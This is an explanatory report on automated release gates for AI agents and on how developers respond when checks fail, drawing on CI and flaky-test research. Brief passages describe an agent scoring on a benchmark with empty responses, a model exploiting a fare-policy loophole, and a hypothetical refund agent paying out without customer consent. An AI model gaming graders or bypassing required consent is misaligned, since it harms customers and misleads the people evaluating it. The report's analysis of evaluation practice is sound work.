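# How developers respond when automated checks block the release of an AI agent

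## Release checks for AI agents and the software practice behind them

A release gate is a point in the release process that a software change can pass only if stated conditions are met. Software teams have used such gates for more than a decade, mostly as automated tests, and teams that build AI agents have begun to add their own tests at the same point. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls other software along the way, for example to look up an order and then refund the customer. An agent evaluation is a set of scenarios that a team runs against an agent and scores with either ordinary code or another model. If the score is too low, the release stops until someone acts, and whether the gate protects anyone depends on how that person responds.

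### From pull request to release

A team keeps the accepted version of its code on a shared main branch. To change it, a developer edits a copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the main branch after checks and review. A server builds the program with the change and runs the tests, while a colleague reads the code. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing every change automatically and merging often, and it is now routine across much of the industry. Before merged code reaches users, the team packages it and commonly tries it on a staging system (a private copy of the live service). The team then releases it, sometimes to a small share of users first so that a bad version does limited damage before the team rolls it back.

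A team can stop a change at any of these stages, but usually does so at the merge. GitHub, a site where many software teams keep their code, lets an administrator mark particular checks as required. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, collaborators then cannot merge until every required check has the status "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". A required check is a blocking check, meaning an automated check whose failure stops a merge or release until someone acts. If an administrator clears the checkbox that makes the check required, the same test can still run and put a red cross next to the pull request, but collaborators can merge even when it fails. It is then an advisory check, which reports a problem without stopping a merge or release.

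The rule has gaps. A skipped check satisfies it, so a change can be merged even if a test never ran. Anyone with write access can set the state of a check, unless the team ties that check to one app. By default, the restrictions do not apply to administrators or to people whose role lets them bypass the restrictions, though teams can turn this exemption off. When an exempt person merges a change despite a failed blocking check, that is an override.

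For agents, vendors recommend the same route with an added evaluation stage. *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists five stages: source, build, evaluate, security scan and deploy. (CD is continuous delivery, which extends CI as far as release.) The evaluation stage covers how accurately the agent completes tasks, how often it makes things up and how well it picks its tools, and a result that misses a threshold blocks the release. AWS also advises teams to rehearse a rollback before they need one. This is a vendor's advice on good practice and doesn't show how many teams follow it.

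### One change to a refund agent

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, check a customer's identity and issue refunds. Much of its behaviour depends on its prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Customers find the agent long-winded, so a developer cuts the prompt from two pages to one. The cut removes a line telling the agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before it pays a refund. The ordinary tests still pass because the refund function works as it did before. Mistakes about refunds can bind a company. *AI Gone Wild*, a note by the law firm Manatt, discusses an airline that had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented.

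Because the pull request touches the prompt, it also starts the agent evaluation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, supplies a vocabulary for this. A task is one scenario with success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. The transcript is the full record of what the agent wrote and did. The outcome is the state of things afterwards: the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way, but what counts is whether the refund exists in the database. The guide includes a sample task in which a frustrated customer wants a refund, with four graders:

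- A program checks that the ticket has the status "resolved" and the refund the status "processed".
- Another program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation.
- The conversation may last ten turns at most.
- A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the shop's policy.

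The customer in such a test is usually also a language model. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It has a simulated shopper or air traveller, a written policy for the agent to follow and a database that the agent can change. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final version and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

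Anthropic's four graders might all miss a refund made without the customer's agreement, because the identity check, the amount and the confirmation message could all be in order. The shop needs a fifth grader to check that the customer said yes before the agent called the refund tool. This example assumes that the shop has one, and that with the shorter prompt the agent skips the question in some conversations.

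### How a score becomes a verdict

The team must combine many small results into one decision. Under Anthropic's guide, a task can require every grader to pass, require a weighted score to reach a threshold, or mix the two. The rule for combining results across tasks can change the decision. Suppose the shop runs 50 scenarios and the agent skips the consent question in four of them. Its 92 percent pass rate clears an 80 percent threshold, but the same result blocks the merge if the shop doesn't let other scores offset a consent failure.

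*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes the release thresholds used for an internal marketing assistant with eight specialised agents. A build moves forward only if it completes at least 80 percent of tasks, keeps the context in 90 percent of multi-turn research conversations, answers within 15 seconds in 95 percent of cases, passes 95 percent of safety tests, and cites evidence in 80 percent of the answers that need it. A build that scores below 70 percent of any target is rejected outright, and engineers decide on anything in between. The rejection line for safety is therefore 66.5 percent, so a build that failed three in ten safety tests would still go to the engineers.

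Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 builds, rejected two and never held one for manual review. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited evidence in only half of the relevant answers. Ordinary CI would have let both builds through. The study illustrates well what an agent evaluation adds to ordinary tests, though the gate's own rules define which builds count as severe failures. It offers little evidence about how people respond, because nobody had to decide whether to release a held build. Removing the safety threshold would not have changed any verdict. *AgentAssay* (2026) also proposes a gate with three results, which sends a release to manual review when the tests are inconclusive or cover too little of the agent's behaviour.

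An earlier paper, *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), describes a stricter design for a system that sorts customer-support tickets. Policy compliance is a hard condition, so a run with violations fails whatever its overall score. Maiorano tested this by removing key safety constraints from the prompt and running 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Compliance fell from 97 percent to zero on one and from 93 percent to zero on the other, and both runs failed the gate. Removing the constraints outright makes the failure easy to detect. In a smaller example, closer to the refund agent, a prompt update dropped one policy reminder, violations rose from zero to 12 percent, and the remedy was to restore the old prompt.

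The first person to see a failure like this is normally the developer who wrote the change and wants it merged. Anthropic's guidance for teams that use its coding agent gives a hypothetical example in which someone trims the agent's instruction file and drops a line that forbids logging the contents of responses. The evaluation gives the agent an old task under the new instructions, and the agent writes a customer's name and phone number into a log. One of the five checks fails. The reviewer sees which one in the output, along with the offending log line, and the instruction goes back in before the merge. The shop's developer would see similar output, with a transcript in which the agent pays out without asking. Anthropic's sample suite also runs every night, and a failure in a nightly run has no pull request attached and no obvious owner.

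### When the verdict is wrong

A check can pass a bad change (a false pass) or block an acceptable one (a false block). According to AWS, loose thresholds produce false passes and tight ones block legitimate work. But many errors come from the tasks and graders, and changing the threshold does not fix them.

Yao and colleagues point out that their own benchmark, τ-bench, allows the same kind of false pass as the refund agent without its fifth grader. An agent can issue a return without the customer's confirmation, against the written policy, and still receive a full score because the final database is correct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a cruder case in the same test. In some tasks, the customer requests something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse.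 An agent that returns empty responses passes these tasks because it leaves the database unchanged. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

False blocks are at least as easy to produce. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, another agent test, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95 percent after repairs to the test and with a less restrictive set-up for the agent. The same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic considers this a better solution, but an airline might well prefer to stop an agent that finds loopholes in its fare rules, so whether this was a false block depends on whose standard the gate is supposed to enforce. Anthropic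 advises reading the transcripts to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer.

Some checks are flaky, meaning they can both pass and fail on the same code. In ordinary software the cause is often timing or a network fault, but an agent can behave differently each time even when everything around it works. The natural response is to rerun the failed check without changing what it checks. Suppose the refund agent asks for consent in three conversations out of four. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75 percent success rate passes three trials in a row about 42 percent of the time. It passes at least one of the three about 98 percent of the time. A team that reruns the check until it passes will therefore release this agent almost every time, and a quarter of its refunds will go out without consent.

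*Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account, describes evaluations that run on every pull request. They give a strong signal when all of them pass or all of them fail, but most runs have mixed results. The writer is somewhat embarrassed to be considering a rule that evaluations must pass "at least once in three tries", which would make them usable as a blocking check. For now, the team treats them as useful context and doesn't use them to block changes.

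### Three settings and one question

The shop's gate belongs to a product team. The people who write the prompt also choose the threshold, maintain the graders and answer for any delay, and they can change the prompt, threshold or graders in an afternoon. An AI laboratory's gate for a new model tests the model itself, which is the result of a long and expensive training run, and senior staff may decide whether to release it under a safety framework that the laboratory has published. A third kind of check comes from a regulator, a large customer or an independent assessor, and the developer cannot lower the threshold or grant itself an exception. A single refund can depend on all three kinds of check. The shop tests its prompt, the laboratory tested the underlying model, and a payment company may require an audit before it lets the agent move money.

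In each setting, developers can respond to a failed check by fixing the agent, repairing the test, rerunning the check, overriding it, lowering the threshold, making the check advisory or deleting it. Any of these may be the right response. A rerun is sensible if the simulated customer crashed, and an override is defensible if the grader is plainly wrong. The check loses its value when developers choose a response without finding out what caused the failure.

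Evidence from ordinary software is relevant because developers there are in a very similar position. Agent evaluations run on the same CI servers as ordinary software tests, show results on the same pull request page and hold up the same merge. AWS describes the two kinds of pipeline as sharing most of their structure. A developer with a deadline has the same options in both. Software projects also have years of records of failures, reruns and merges, so researchers can count what developers did as well as ask them. Agent teams have not been running these checks long enough to have a comparable record.

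Agent evaluations may still differ from ordinary software tests in three ways. The first is that agent results vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with the randomness setting at zero wherever a model had one. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. A developer may therefore have a better reason to rerun a failed agent evaluation than a failed ordinary test.

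The harm may be rare and severe. In the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, while high-severity violations were rare. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. A small test suite can easily miss such failures. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one conversation in a thousand, a run of 50 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of including one. Developers who see only passes and false blocks from a check have little reason to respect it.

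The fix may also be slow. The shop can restore a deleted line in minutes, but if the failure came with a switch to a new model, there may be nothing to restore except the old model. Anthropic needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation to get its assistant to search the web neither too often nor too rarely. *Building an internal agent* expects that the more complex workflows will have to move out of the language model and into ordinary code.

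## How software teams adopt automated checks

In the mid-2010s, a developer who wanted continuous integration for an open-source project needed an account with a service such as Travis CI and one configuration file. In *Continuous integration in a social-coding world*, Vasilescu, van Schuylenburg and colleagues (2015) looked at 223 large, active GitHub projects in March 2014. They found that 206 had set up Travis CI, but the service had no record of a build (an automated run that compiles and tests the code) for 93 of those. Among Java projects, the share without builds was about 70 percent. Adoption was 92 percent counted by set-ups but 51 percent counted by projects with builds, and neither figure measures whether developers acted on failures.

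Among the projects that did run builds, direct changes by trusted developers passed more often than pull requests in 39 of the 45 projects where the difference was statistically significant. These numbers come from a corrected version of the paper, and some later papers mistakenly report the opposite. A lower pass rate for pull requests is not evidence that CI is failing, since teams want to find faults at that stage.

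### Who adopts CI

*Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects* (Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues, 2016) is the largest of the early studies. Of its 34,544 GitHub projects, 40 percent used a CI service that the researchers could detect, so the true share was probably higher. Use rose with project popularity, from 23 percent in the least popular group to 70 percent in the most popular.

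Hilton and colleagues also emailed 4,508 developers and got 442 replies. Among respondents who used CI, 88 percent said it made them less worried about breaking the build, and 80 percent said it helped them catch bugs earlier. Only 35 respondents didn't use CI, most often because the project's developers weren't familiar enough with it (47 percent) or the project had no automated tests (44 percent). Those percentages stand for about 16 and 15 people, so the order means little. Without tests, a CI server can do little more than confirm that the code compiles. But one respondent whose project had tests wrote that in four years they had "yet to catch a single bug."

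### What changes after adoption

Projects that used continuous integration (CI) released 0.54 versions a month, compared with 0.24 for projects that didn't. Hilton and colleagues take this as support for the claim that CI helps projects release more often. But the projects that adopted CI were already releasing 0.34 versions a month beforehand, so a third of the gap existed before they adopted it. Comparing users with non-users mixes the effect of CI with whatever led some teams to choose it.

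Comparing the same projects before and after adoption, which removes fixed differences between teams, still shows a rise from 0.34 to 0.54. But projects also gain contributors and users over the years, and any effect of that growth is counted as an effect of CI.

*(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects* (Baltes, Knack and colleagues, 2018) covers 93 projects for a year before and a year after their first Travis CI build. A team following the main advice of continuous integration (CI) would make smaller changes and commit them (save them to the shared history) more often. But the median rate in weeks with any activity went from 2.5 commits to 2.0, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the typical commit changed one file in both years. The only noticeable change was in merges, which rose from 14 to 19 percent of all commits.

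The share of merges also rose in projects without CI. Baltes and colleagues split the history of 60 such projects at its midpoint and found that the share rose from 12 to 19 percent. The increase among the 93 projects that adopted Travis CI is therefore more likely to come from projects maturing and pull requests becoming popular everywhere than from CI. However, some of the 93 projects may have used a different CI system before Travis CI, which would hide a real change in habits.

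A similar thing happened with delivery time, the wait between merging a change and releasing it. In 2018 Bernardo, da Costa and Kulesza reported that 51.3 percent of 87 projects delivered merged changes faster after adopting continuous integration (CI). Guo and Leitner (2019), in *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time*, repeated the analysis on the same data and on two new sets of projects. The projects in one set had never used CI, so Guo and Leitner gave each a mock adoption date 38 percent of the way through its life, the average point at which the original projects had adopted CI.

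| Projects | Adopted CI | Delivered faster in the later period |
|---|---|---|
| Original 87, as first reported | Yes | 51.3% |
| Original 87, analysed again | Yes | 47.9% |
| 54 new projects | Yes | 58% |
| 28 comparison projects | No | 59.2% |

The percentages appear to exclude projects with no statistically significant change in delivery time, so the last row probably means 16 projects out of 27. Even so, projects without CI sped up about as often as projects with it. Guo and Leitner found that this is because a merged change waits for the next release, so the wait depends mainly on when in the release cycle the merge happens. Neither they nor the original researchers found that projects released significantly more often after adopting CI. This is hard to reconcile with the rise Hilton and colleagues measured, although the samples differ and each result may hold for its own projects.

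One difference that remained in the comparison was that projects handled more pull requests per release after adopting CI, while the comparison projects showed no such increase. This is the best evidence in these studies that CI changes something, because growth alone should have produced the increase in both groups. The inference still depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, and Guo and Leitner concede that a team that never adopts CI may have different goals and ways of working.

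They also tried regression discontinuity, which fits one trend before the adoption date and another after it, then looks for a jump between them. Slow growth produces no jump, so this method is stronger than comparing averages. But a team chooses when to adopt CI, and it may recruit a maintainer or write its first serious tests in the same month. The data were also very noisy. The straight-line and curved models never explained more than 35 percent of the variation in how long a project's pull requests waited to be merged. Assigning CI to some teams at random, or at random dates, would give a much firmer answer, but none of these studies did so.

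### Broken builds and thin tests

The effects may be so small partly because the studies treat CI as something a project either has or lacks. Hilton and colleagues considered whether teams might install CI and then ignore it, but thought this unlikely because GitHub displays the result so prominently. Practitioners were less confident, and had coined the term "CI theatre" for "the illusion of practising continuous integration while not really practising it".

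*Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) looked for poor continuous integration practices in 1,270 open-source projects with build records from 2012 to 2016. Its best-known result is that 85 percent of the projects had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days, although the standard advice is to fix a broken main branch immediately. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an active project is counted even if it had only one such build in several years. The researchers also chose the four-day cut-off from their own data, as the time by which three-quarters of the broken builds were fixed. Their finding that 60 percent of projects commit too rarely has the same flaw, since the cut-off was the sample's average.

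Large projects typically repaired a broken build within a day, while projects with under 1,000 lines of code took about 20 days on average. Felidré and colleagues suggest that a small project may depend on one person and have few users to complain. Tiny open-source projects are a poor model for a company with paying customers, but they are fairly similar to an internal agent that one engineer maintains on the side.

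A build can also pass when its tests run little of the code. Test coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, and Felidré and colleagues could find it for only 51 projects. The average was 79 percent, which is probably higher than the average for all projects, because teams that publish their coverage are likely to care about it. The lowest was 4 percent, for ConnectBot. Its coverage later rose to 29 percent in a single commit that excluded some directories from the build. The exclusion may have been reasonable, since those directories may have held code that did not belong to the project. But ConnectBot would then have passed a check that required 25 percent coverage, whether or not its tests had improved.

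*Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022) measures continuous integration monthly, rather than as a yes-or-no question, using the share of days with a build, the share of days with a commit, and the median time that builds stay broken. An agent team could similarly record how often its evaluation runs, how long a failing score stands before someone deals with it, and how much of the agent's behaviour the scenarios cover.

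### Gates set without the developers

Developers may also avoid engaging with a check because someone else chose it. For *An Empirical Characterization of Bad Practices in Continuous Integration*, Zampetti, Vassallo and colleagues (2020) interviewed 13 specialists at six companies and read 2,322 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They catalogued 79 bad practices from these sources, and 26 practitioners from 21 companies then rated how much each one mattered.

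The catalogue includes quality gates based only on the customer's wishes. A quality gate here is a condition on the code itself, such as minimum coverage or a limit on complexity. "Our client dictates the quality gates," one interviewee said. "We have only to meet these gates." Zampetti and colleagues argue that customers seldom know the code well enough to set these conditions, and may choose limits so strict that builds fail for no useful reason or omit checks that only a developer would think of.

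Of the 24 raters who answered, about ten (42 percent) considered this a relevant problem and about seven (29 percent) did not. Even if it is a problem, developers should not necessarily set their gates alone, because they can pick a threshold they already meet. The catalogue includes a version of that too, in which a team sets its coverage threshold at whatever level earlier builds reached. Slightly more raters rejected this as a problem than accepted it.

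Respondents objected more strongly to gates that managers use to monitor individual developers. 52 percent rated this monitoring as a relevant problem, and 36 percent did not. Interviewees said it harms productivity and teamwork. This is a reason for teams building AI agents to be careful with dashboards that rank engineers by failed evaluations.

The ratings also show which reactions to a failure practitioners find acceptable:

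| Practice | A relevant problem | Not a relevant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring notifications of problems | 64% | 16% |
| Reporting a build as successful although a task failed | 64% | 28% |
| Leaving a failed build while working on other changes | 58% | 12% |
| Skipping steps of the pipeline arbitrarily | 46% | 46% |
| Rerunning failed tests within the same build | 20% | 52% |

The even split on skipped steps surprised Zampetti and colleagues, who had read a post about developers disabling tests to get a build to pass. They attributed the tolerance for reruns to flaky tests, which 69 percent of raters considered a problem in themselves. These ratings suggest that practitioners disapprove of ignoring a failure much more than of rerunning the test until it passes. There were 26 raters, so each one moves a result by about four points, and the researchers recruited them through chains of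 contacts. The catalogue is good evidence that these practices occur in real companies, but it can't show how common they are.

### How firms use agent evaluations

Many agent teams do not yet have a release gate that developers could ignore. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, includes a survey of 27 firms that make AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and a gate needs criteria to block a release. At 19, developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model version had improved the product.

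*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a larger survey, covers 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 74 percent relied primarily on human evaluation. Scoring by another model was the next most common method. Teams with agents in live use relied on human evaluation somewhat more than the whole group, which also included experimental and research systems, and they were more likely to combine it with automated scoring. When a team combines the two, the automated score is probably advisory, even if the pipeline diagram shows otherwise.

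Some firms allow certain production changes on automated evaluation results alone, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results of ongoing polling by the technology news site VentureBeat of its readers and panel members. Among respondents whose firms deploy autonomous agents, 56 percent said their firms either allowed such changes or were building towards that within a year, compared with 75 percent in July.

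The 56 percent includes 32 percent who already allowed such changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24 percent who were still building. August had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with autonomous agents, so about 38 were already releasing some changes this way.

Plumb considers the drop a meaningful shift among the firms surveyed. The figure also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88 to 61 percent, so their larger share of the August sample (53 percent, compared with 44 percent in July) does not fully explain the drop. Over the same month, the share of agent-deploying firms that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent, an increase Plumb describes as statistically significant.

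There are still good reasons to doubt the trend. Each month's respondents were a separate group of volunteers, and a significance test cannot correct for who chose to answer. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) reports a figure of 66 percent for an earlier wave of 157 respondents in June, though this may include firms without autonomous agents, so the figure rose before it fell. Between July and August, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent. Companies rarely change their tools that fast, so the simplest explanation is that different companies answered, which could also account for much of the fall in trust. The August survey is reasonable evidence that a minority of these firms already release some low-risk changes without review, but poor evidence that trust was falling among firms in general.

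Wording matters at least as much as sampling. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) describes a survey by the cloud services company Caylent, also published in August, in which 98 percent of enterprise leaders would let agents make production changes autonomously "provided the right safeguards are in place". That condition makes it easy to agree. VentureBeat's question is more concrete, but it concerns what a team does after an agent passes an evaluation. A firm could require a passing evaluation before every unreviewed release and still override most failed evaluations.

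In the August wave of VentureBeat's survey, 61 percent of respondents whose firms evaluate agents before deployment said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. Like the 85 percent for broken builds, this figure counts firms with at least one bad case, so a firm with hundreds of releases could easily be included even if its evaluation caught most faults. Machine Learning Times reports that the share was about half in the June wave, and that only one in twenty respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. The weakness those respondents cited most was that evaluation results did not match real-world outcomes.

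## How unreliable failures lower developers' trust

When a check fails, the developer doesn't know whether the change is at fault. Suppose a developer on the shop's team rewords the refund agent's greeting, and the evaluation fails on a refund scenario. The developer reads the transcript, finds nothing connected to the greeting, and reruns the evaluation, which passes. This takes half an hour. The next time the scenario fails, the developer spends ten minutes on it, and after a few more false alarms reruns the evaluation without opening the transcript. When an edit does break the refund step, the failure looks like the earlier ones, so the developer again reruns the evaluation without opening the transcript.

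Each of these decisions is fairly sensible on its own. But investigating a false block takes the developer's time immediately, while dismissing a genuine failure usually causes the developer no trouble that day. The fault appears later, often in front of a customer, and someone else may have to deal with it. Developers who learn from this experience will probably take failures less seriously than the evidence justifies.

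Habchi, Haben and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners about flaky tests for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*. One said that "if you do not fix flaky tests, people will start ignoring them" and then introduce real bugs. A start-up executive recalled that flakiness was tolerable in a team of five, where everyone knew which test was unreliable, but became a problem when the company grew and people had to keep explaining it to newcomers. Three of the 14 said developers are more willing to add flaky tests to a suite that already has many. The interviewees all had experience with flaky tests, so they can describe how trust declines but not how often it does.

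### How many failures are genuine

The share of failures that are genuine depends on how many changes are defective, how many of those the check catches, and how often it blocks acceptable changes. Bayes' rule combines the three:

share genuine = (defective × caught) ÷ (defective × caught + acceptable × falsely blocked)

If 5 percent of 1,000 changes are defective and a check catches 90 percent of defects, it blocks 45 of the 50 defective changes. The false-block rate determines how many of the 950 acceptable changes it also blocks.

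| False-block rate | Genuine failures | False blocks | Share of failures that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 5% | 45 | 47 or 48 | 49% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The check finds 45 of the 50 defective changes in all three rows, but at a 10 percent false-block rate, a developer has to investigate about three failures to find one defect. If developers then dismiss half of all failures without reading them, the gate stops only 22 or 23 of the defective changes.

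A false-block rate of 10 percent is easy to reach. If an evaluation has 100 scenarios, each of which fails wrongly once in 1,000 runs, and any one failure blocks the merge, nearly one run in ten will contain a false block. (This assumes that the scenarios fail independently.)

When defects are rare, false blocks make up a larger share of failures. If only 1 percent of changes are defective, a 2 percent false-block rate means that just 31 percent of failures are genuine. To get back to 70 percent, the team would have to cut the false-block rate to about 0.4 percent. A safety check for rare but serious faults therefore needs a much lower false-block rate than an ordinary test for developers to trust it as much.

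### What developers report

*Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 121 developers, recruited through social media, personal contacts and practitioner sites. Forty percent dealt with flaky tests at least weekly, and 79 percent considered them a moderate to serious problem. The survey also asked respondents to list the main problems in their own words, and 77 percent said flaky tests were time-consuming, while 73 percent said a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky. The researchers infer that developers may then ignore the test and miss a real failure, though the 73 percent were describing the tests and did not say in this answer that they ignored them.

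Lost trust is also a common complaint elsewhere. In a survey of 335 professional developers and testers, respondents worried more about losing trust in test results than about the computing cost of reruns. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of research and practitioners' writing, lists five articles by practitioners about lost trust in builds.

Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests*, came closer to asking about behaviour. They received 170 responses through Twitter, LinkedIn and a regional business forum. Respondents rated their agreement with eight statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), and how often they took various actions from 0 (never) to 3 (often). The researchers compared people who encountered flaky tests at least monthly with people who encountered them less often.

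| Statement or action | At least monthly | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky tests make me more likely to ignore possibly genuine failures | 2.32 | 1.96 |
| Flaky tests lead to a loss of confidence in testing | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| I take no action on a flaky test | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| I try to repair a flaky test | 2.23 | 2.64 |

The first row has the largest gap of the eight statements, and it fits the idea that repeated false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. If frequent flakiness led people to ignore failures by lowering their confidence, the first group should also report a greater loss of confidence, but in the second row it reports slightly less. Perhaps people who see flaky tests every week stop seeing them as a reason to doubt testing in general, even though they skip individual failures.

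The last two rows suggest that ignoring failures may cause frequent flakiness as well as result from it, because teams that leave flaky tests alone will accumulate more of them. Large systems with many network connections could also have both more flaky tests and busier developers. Parry and colleagues report only average scores and ranks, and could not verify that respondents were developers. Their survey is decent evidence that developers recognise in themselves a temptation to ignore failures, but it can't show how many genuine failures they ignored or whether flakiness was the reason.

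Respondents were least likely to agree that genuine failures are hard to tell from flaky ones. If developers can tell them apart, they don't have to treat all failures alike, and the Bayes calculation is too pessimistic. Records from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, give some reason to doubt that they can. Eck and colleagues asked Mozilla developers about 248 failures that the organisation had labelled as intermittent. In 24 cases, the developer who fixed the failure had found that it was permanent.

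### How common unreliable failures are

The best-known figures come from Google in the 2010s. Habchi and colleagues cite the company's reports that 16 percent of its tests showed some flakiness and that 84 percent of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Reruns of flaky tests took between 2 and 16 percent of the testing budget. *Empirical Analysis of Factors and their Effect on Test Flakiness* (2019) gives a much lower Google figure, with flaky tests accounting for 4.56 percent of 1.6 million failed test cases. Both figures could be right, because a test that breaks and stays broken for 50 runs adds 50 failed cases but only one change from pass to fail. The 84 percent is closer to a developer's experience, since new failures are the ones that interrupt work. Some of the failures it counts may have been real, because a flaky test can also catch a real bug.

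In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) collected almost 4.9 million builds between September 2023 and August 2024 from 1,960 open-source Java projects that use GitHub's CI service. After excluding reruns that GitHub triggers when a maintainer approves a newcomer's build, they had 52,610 rerun builds. In 67.7 percent of these, at least one job both passed and failed on the same code. Just over half of the projects had at least one such build.

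The two-thirds figure can't be applied to all failures, because developers choose which builds to rerun and presumably choose the ones that look suspicious. The 35,634 flaky builds were only 0.7 percent of all builds, though the true share must be higher because nobody reran most of the others. Some of the flaky builds were also blocked correctly. For example, a build fails if its pull request lacks a required label, then passes on a rerun once someone adds the label. Ge and Zhang count this as flaky because the code did not change. Such cases are probably a small minority, since flaky tests accounted for 65 percent of the flaky failures and network faults for another 16 percent.

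Rerun builds took a median of two hours from the start of the first run to the end of the last, compared with two minutes for other builds. Much of the two hours may have passed before anyone noticed the failure or started the rerun, so the figure measures how long the result was in doubt more than how long anyone worked on it.

Unreliable, or "flaky", tests often fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of 24 Java projects whose test suites other researchers had each run 10,000 times. The projects had 810 flaky tests, and 75 percent of these belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. In one project, two login tests failed in the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because the connection was refused. Network trouble contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and unreliable outside services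 or libraries contributed to 14. However, 12 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had no clear cluster.

When failures cluster, thirteen failed tests may all come from one dropped connection, so a long list of failures is not necessarily strong evidence of a serious fault. Similarly, the shop's refund scenarios could all fail together if they called one simulated payment service and that service went down. But clustering also means that a given number of flaky tests causes fewer false blocks than the calculation with 100 independent scenarios implies, and one repair can fix a dozen tests.

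Unreliable failures sometimes have a cause outside the developer's own project. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud computing projects that share many of their tests. Developers there can request a rerun by writing "recheck". The researchers looked for repeated builds of the same code that gave different results, and found 29,911 flaky builds. The 22 percent of flaky test jobs that were flaky in more than one project produced 61 percent of the flaky builds. The problem affected 378 projects, or 55 percent of those using the main CI system.

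Xiao and colleagues also report that the number of affected projects rose from 52 in 2020 to 378 in 2024. This appears to be a running total, and they collected the code reviews only in 2023 and 2024, so earlier years are probably under-represented. Their finding that flaky failures are concentrated in shared jobs is more useful. One test of a storage feature was flaky in more than a dozen projects, and developers suspected that a change in an outside library was the cause. A developer whose merge fails because of that test may have no authority to fix it and little to gain from studying it.

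### Repeatable failures that have nothing to do with the change

A check can fail consistently for a reason unrelated to the change it is testing. A colleague may have already broken the main branch, or a new version of a library may be incompatible with the project. Something really is broken, but for a developer whose acceptable change cannot merge, the failure is a false block.

Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, examined 77,354 build failures in seven open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They first searched the discussions for words such as "unrelated", which flagged 13 percent of the failures. They then read the logs and comments for random samples from each project and judged 1,179 of 2,510 failures, or 47 percent, to be unrelated to the change. The samples were of similar size although the projects were not, and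 weighting by each project's total failures lowers the share to about 42 percent. By either estimate, developers left most unrelated failures unlabelled, so a count based on their comments misses most of them.

The median time between the failure notice and a comment calling the failure unrelated was about four hours. This is elapsed time, so it includes meetings, other work and sleep, although Huang and colleagues call it "time misspent". In one case, the notice was posted before five in the morning and the comment came 19 hours later.

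Huang and colleagues also studied 371 confirmed cases to learn why developers considered the failure unrelated. In 35 percent, the developer gave no reason. Another 20 percent involved failing tests outside the scope of the change, and a similar share came from outside interference such as a library update. In the 17 percent where the failure could not be reproduced, it looks much like a flaky failure, although Huang and colleagues define unrelated failures as different from flaky ones. The sample leaves out failures that a developer doubted were related but others later confirmed were, so it can't be used to measure how often quick dismissals were wrong.

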